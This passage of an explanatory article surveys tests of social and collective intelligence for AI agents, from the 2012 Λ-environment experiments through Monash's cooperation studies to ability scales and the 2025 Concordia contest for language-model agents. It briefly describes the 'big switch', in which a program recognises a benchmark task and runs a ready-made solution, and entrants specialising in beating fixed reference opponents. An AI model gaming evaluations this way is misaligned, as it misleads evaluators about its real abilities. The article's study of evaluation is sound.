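The other scores were low because the agents failed to learn, not because they divided the reward. With the random agent present, the three learners together collected less than 0.06 after 10,000 steps, whereas a single learner had nearly 0.5 by then. The four learners in the two teams together collected about 0.2 after 100,000 steps. In both cases, most of the positive reward went uncollected.

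It is doubtful that the learners failed at anything social. The follower ignores its rivals, yet it outscored all three learners in the six-agent run. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo later wrote that a social test should leave out problems that general intelligence can solve by itself, and following Good looks like one of them. The researchers could have checked this by replacing the random agent with a lamp that showed one of seven colours at random and took no rewards. The lamp would have made the tables seven times larger, just as the random agent did. If the learners' scores had collapsed in the same way, the cause would have been memory and not the presence of another agent.

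The random agent's negative score is a separate problem: the environments were no longer balanced. A random agent's score now depends on how much of the positive reward the other agents take. If all the ordinary agents moved at random, the symmetry between Good and Evil would bring each agent's score back to zero. An examiner could correct for the imbalance by running a random agent in the examinee's place, with the same companions, and subtracting its score from the examinee's. The loss was small in these experiments because rewards fade quickly and a wandering agent mostly finds cells with almost nothing in them, but it would matter more among agents that were better at finding Good.

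### Other learners and other ways of sharing

The researchers knew their choice of learners limited their conclusions. All three learn directly from rewards without building a model of the environment, and they keep a separate entry for each situation. The researchers suggested repeating the experiments with programs that do build a model and that use function approximation, which estimates values from features that many situations share. What such a program learns in one position carries over to similar ones, and it could in principle learn to disregard the random agent. The researchers also suggested algorithms made for several learners at once, such as Frequency Adjusted Q-learning.

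The preprint proposes changes to the reward rules. One is to replace the ordinary average with a geometric or harmonic mean, so that strong agents would have a reason to look after weak ones. A geometric mean is zero whenever one member's reward is zero, however much the others collect. It does not work with negative numbers, so it would require a different reward scale. Another proposal is to remove Good and Evil and let the agents create rewards for each other, which would leave room for communication and more elaborate alliances.

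### Weak agents as a social test

The researchers suggested that examiners using the Darwin–Wallace distribution could perhaps measure social intelligence with agents less intelligent than the examinee. The learners' scores had fallen sharply among very simple agents, and the preprint describes even the first generation as a big leap in difficulty. This was encouraging because a common worry was that selection would need many generations to produce agents good enough for a social test.

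The first half of this claim, that weak agents can make a test much harder, is well supported, at least for learners of this kind. The second half does not follow. A random agent has no plans to anticipate and cannot be persuaded or deceived, so the best response is mostly to ignore it. An agent that does this shows that it can filter out noise. Weak agents with some regular behaviour might be more useful, because an examinee could gain by predicting them, but the experiments did not measure whether any learner predicted them.

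In a 2011 comparison, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference between people and Q-learning. The group next suggested repeating the comparison with other agents in the environments. They guessed that people would still cope, mostly because people handle noise much better than Q-learning does, and that a difference would then appear.

The guess is plausible, but people could not do sessions of the same length. At the four seconds per move that the researchers had allowed in 2011, 10,000 steps would take about 11 hours. In a session of 80 steps, the longest that people had done, Q-learning would hardly have begun to fill its table, while a person who noticed that one symbol brought good rewards could follow it. People would probably win, but they might do so for the same reason as the trivial follower, and then the result would be weak evidence of social ability. Including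 the follower in the comparison would help to show whether people were doing more than following.

Insa Cabrera's doctoral thesis, *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence* (2016), supervised by Hernández-Orallo, revisits the 2012 experiments. It still presents the comparison with people as an experiment worth doing. No report of such a comparison has turned up, though one may exist.

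## Later measurements: from groups of agents to current AI systems

From 2015, researchers at Monash University, a partner in the ANYNT project, used the anytime test to study how much better a group of agents that help each other does than its members would do alone. The 2012 experiments had measured how other agents change one agent's score. Chmait, Dowe and colleagues cited those experiments in *Observation, Communication and Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems* as a practical use of the test on artificial agents. Insa-Cabrera joined them for a larger study, *Factors of Collective Intelligence* (2016).

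### Groups that share information

Their environment, Λ* (lambda star), is a rectangular grid whose opposite edges join, so an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. Good and Evil move around the grid in repeating patterns. An agent gets 1 for being in Good's cell, 0.5 for being in a neighbouring cell and 0 if it is further away. Evil subtracts the same amounts, so an agent in Good's cell with Evil in a neighbouring cell gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

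These rewards never run out, so ten agents in Good's cell would each get the full reward, whereas in 2012 they would have had to split it. A low score can therefore no longer be due to another agent taking the reward. But this also removes competition, since no agent loses anything by telling the others where Good is.

Most of the groups consisted of "local search" agents. Such an agent sees its own cell and the eight around it, and moves to the one with the highest reward, or at random if they are all equal. The researchers gave these agents four ways to cooperate:

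- Pooling: all members see what any member sees.
- Auctions: at each step, the agent that sees the highest reward names a cell for everyone to head for.
- Fake rewards: agents mark cells near a reward they have seen. The marks attract other agents but don't count towards the score.
- Imitation: an oracle that knows Good's next move joins the group, and the others follow it whenever they can see it. Its own score doesn't count.

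Q-learning and SARSA agents cooperated by sharing one table. They trained for 100 rounds before each session and stopped learning when it began. Their tables recorded only the agent's own cell and the step number, which makes 5,000 situations on a 10×10 grid over 50 steps. This total is the same however many companions an agent has, so the table growth that held back the learners in 2012 could not occur.

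Each score below is an average over 1,000 sessions of 50 steps, with groups of ten agents. The researchers measured how hard Good is to find as the logarithm of the number of ways to place Good and Evil on the grid. A 10×10 grid allows 100 × 99 = 9,900 placements (about 13 bits), and a 30×30 grid allows 809,100 (nearly 20 bits).

| Agents | 13.2 bits | 17.2 bits | 19.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local search, alone | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
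| Local search, fake rewards | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Local search, auctions | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Local search, pooling | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Local search, imitation | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| SARSA, alone | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| SARSA, shared table | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Oracle, alone | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Every form of cooperation beat working alone, but the best one depended on the size of the grid. Following the oracle worked best on the smallest grid. On the largest, pooling scored five times as much as a lone agent, and following the oracle scored less than twice as much, probably because an agent has to meet the oracle before it can follow it. Pooling widens the search because a lone agent sees 9 of 900 cells, while ten agents can see up to 90. Chmait concluded in *Understanding and Measuring Collective Intelligence Across Different Cognitive Systems* that relying on one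 expert does not guarantee a group's best performance.

To separate finding Good from predicting its moves, the researchers also started every agent next to Good. The local search groups then did no better than lone agents, so their whole advantage had come from finding Good sooner. The groups of learners kept an advantage, and more complex movement patterns hurt them less than they hurt lone learners. This is probably in large part because ten learners writing to one table give it ten times as many corrections. Neither kind of group had to work out what another agent wanted or believed.

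The 2015 study tested whether groups of 20 local search agents benefit more from seeing further or from communicating further. For each pair of ranges, the researchers compared a group with more communication and less sight to a group with the two swapped. When agents broadcast what they saw, the group with more communication scored higher in 272 of 276 comparisons. The score of nearly blind agents rose from 0.09 to 0.35 as their broadcasts reached further. When agents communicated through fake rewards instead, the group with more communication scored higher in only 11 comparisons, and extending the communication range sometimes lowered the score.

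### One score for a group

Chmait and colleagues scored a group by the average reward per member and step:

$$\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{T} r_{ij}$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $T$ is the number of steps and $r_{ij}$ is the reward of agent $j$ at step $i$. The 2014 definition of social intelligence, by contrast, counts only one examinee's reward.

A group's average score can hide large differences between its members. In one experiment, the researchers arranged local search agents in a tree, where each agent received information from those below it. Agents at the top scored far above the average. But about half the agents had none below them and in effect worked alone, so the group's score stayed low. A fully connected group did best, though it needs $n(n-1)/2$ connections, or 2,415 for 70 agents.

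Neither an agent's individual score nor its group's average measures what the agent contributes. Suppose one agent in a group that pools observations receives everyone else's but never sends its own. It will score about as well as the others, and the group's average will barely change. To measure its contribution, an examiner has to run the group with and without it.

Hernández-Orallo's 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds* discusses teams in the chapter *Evaluating Collective and Hybrid Systems*. According to the chapter, an examiner can in principle treat a team as an individual if it has a single interface to the outside, but the evaluation has to change if members see and do different things. A shared reward doesn't guarantee cooperation, because members of a large team may get lazy when nobody notices their effort, or may have no means of communicating. A single random agent can also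 badly disrupt a team, as had happened to the cooperating learners in 2012. The chapter leaves open which mix of abilities makes a good team.

### From one score to many abilities

By then Hernández-Orallo had moved away from a single universal score. In 2014, with Dowe and M. Victoria Hernández-Lloreda, he proposed "universal psychometrics", which would measure the mental abilities of people, animals, machines and groups of them within one framework. In a talk abstract, *Measuring (machine) intelligence universally*, he presented it as an extension of the universal intelligence test to a wider range of abilities. He wrote that the field would still have to evaluate social intelligence, because organisations would come to mix people and machines with very different abilities.

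Hernández-Orallo gave his reasons at more length two years later in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016). The article distinguished task-oriented evaluation, which measures how well a system does a particular job, from ability-oriented evaluation, which measures what lets it do many jobs. Task-oriented evaluation is enough for a chess program, but a household robot or personal assistant will get tasks that nobody foresaw, so its users need to know how well it reasons or learns. A preprint of the article, *AI Evaluation* (2016), described the "big switch", a shortcut that can defeat a collection of tasks. A program that uses it recognises which problem it is facing and runs a ready-made solution.

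An ability, in his sense, is necessary for a range of tasks but not sufficient for any of them. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability and other things. This makes abilities harder to measure than task performance, because the examiner has to infer them from results on tasks that also require something else. Social ability in the Λ environments has to be inferred in this way.

The preprint also discusses tests in which systems play each other, such as chess tournaments and robot football. Their results depend on the opponents, so scores from different years are hard to compare. Organisers can keep old entrants in the competition as a common reference, but newcomers may then specialise in beating them. Hernández-Orallo suggested generating new opponents from a programming language for agents, and giving them extra information or better sensors to make up for their lack of skill.

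One experiment in the preprint tested the effect of choosing better opponents. Hernández-Orallo ran 2,000 generated programs with 50 different teams of competitors each, for a total of 100,000 sessions of 300 steps. He then picked the eight best agents and used them in a second round. Average rewards fell and the range of results widened. This is roughly one step of the selection that the Darwin–Wallace papers had proposed, and it supports the idea that selected opponents can make a test harder and separate examinees better. It does not show that further steps would produce opponents with social skills.

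The preprint describes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model as an example of how psychologists organise abilities. The model places ten broad human abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, under general intelligence, but none is specifically social. *Identifying Social Skills* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017), another chapter of the book, suggests candidates for social abilities: modelling other minds, imitation, manipulation, learning from demonstrations and modelling oneself. The chapter also keeps the older approach, in which a population of agents serves as its own reference, much as in evolution. But an examiner who treats social skills as separate abilities can also look for them one at a time. Later, *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo's chapter for the OECD, proposed 14 abilities for describing AI systems.

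### Rating the demands of written tasks

A profile of abilities needs a scale for each one. Psychologists often use item response theory, which gives the probability that an examinee with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly. A common version is:

$$p(\theta) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $b$ is the question's difficulty, $c$ is the chance of a correct guess and $a$ determines how sharply the question separates weak from strong examinees. With $a = 1.5$, $b = 3$ and $c = 0.1$, examinees at levels 2, 3 and 4 succeed 26%, 55% and 84% of the time, respectively.

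Testers normally estimate a question's difficulty, $b$, from the results of a group of examinees. The same question looks harder if the group is weak, so the scale depends on who took the test, much as a tournament score depends on the opponents. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), co-authored by Hernández-Orallo, avoids this by having a language model use written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question requires.

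There are 18 rubrics. *Scales++* (2025), a later work, uses the scales to pick small but informative subsets of benchmark questions. The dimensions it adopted include "Mind modelling and social cognition", logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science. In that work, the language model GPT-4o rated every question from 0 to 5 on each dimension.

The ratings turn a list of right and wrong answers into a profile of a model's abilities. Suppose a model correctly answers most questions that demand level 4 in quantitative reasoning, but starts to fail at level 2 in social cognition. It should then struggle with a negotiation problem that has easy arithmetic and a social demand of 4, even if its average score is high.

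The researchers applied the method to 15 language models and 63 tasks. They also trained a predictor to estimate whether a given model will answer a question correctly, using the question's demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. It did better than predictors that used the question's text without these ratings, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data.

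That is good evidence for the scales as a set but weaker evidence for the social scale, because the knowledge and reasoning scales might account for nearly all of the predictive accuracy. A direct test would be to remove the social ratings and see whether predictions on social questions get worse. The scales also depend on the judgement of the language model that applies the rubrics, though not on the models under test.

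Written questions have an advantage over the Λ test because every examinee faces the same ones. With a live partner, each reply changes what happens next, so two examinees soon face different problems. Suppose, in a written question, Ana puts a key in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves it to a shelf, and the examinee must say where Ana will look for it first. Answering requires a model of Ana's beliefs but no skill at finding cells or learning from reward. An examiner can also change the story so that Ana sees Ben move the key, and compare the answers.

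That is also why written questions miss much of social ability. In a conversation, Ben might lie about the key, and the examinee would have to decide whether to trust him and what to ask. The examinee might correctly answer a question about what Ben believes and still fail to use this when bargaining with him. A fixed question can't measure whether an agent adapts to a partner over many exchanges or can persuade anyone.

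### Agents with unfamiliar partners

Work on live interaction has also continued. Hernández-Orallo and Y. Zhao have studied learners that both cooperate and compete in a predator–prey game. A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference extended such tests to language models, using Concordia, a simulation in which agents interact in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Hernández-Orallo is a co-author, but that alone doesn't mean the contest grew out of the 2012 experiments.

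In a mixed-motive scenario, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A buyer who values an item at 10 and a seller who values it at 6 both gain from any price in between, but the buyer wants to pay 6 and the seller wants 10. If they don't agree on a price, neither gains anything. The contest's scenarios ranged from negotiation to collective action, where a group benefits only if enough members do their part. Entrants' agents had to find mutual gains with various partners, in situations they had not trained on.

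Smith and colleagues found that the agents still fell well short of reliable cooperation, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce norms, tasks a Λ agent could hardly attempt. The agents were from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since.

The Concordia contest differs from the earlier experiments in its choice of other agents. In 2012, a learner met the same few companions throughout a session. Chmait and colleagues mostly put an agent among others of its own kind. In the contest, the partners were varied and unfamiliar, so an agent could not do well just by settling into a routine with one of them.

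The score still depends on which partners the organisers pick, so a new edition with newer language models as partners would be a different test. Keeping some of the old partners would help compare scores between editions, but entrants could prepare for those partners, so they would no longer be unfamiliar.
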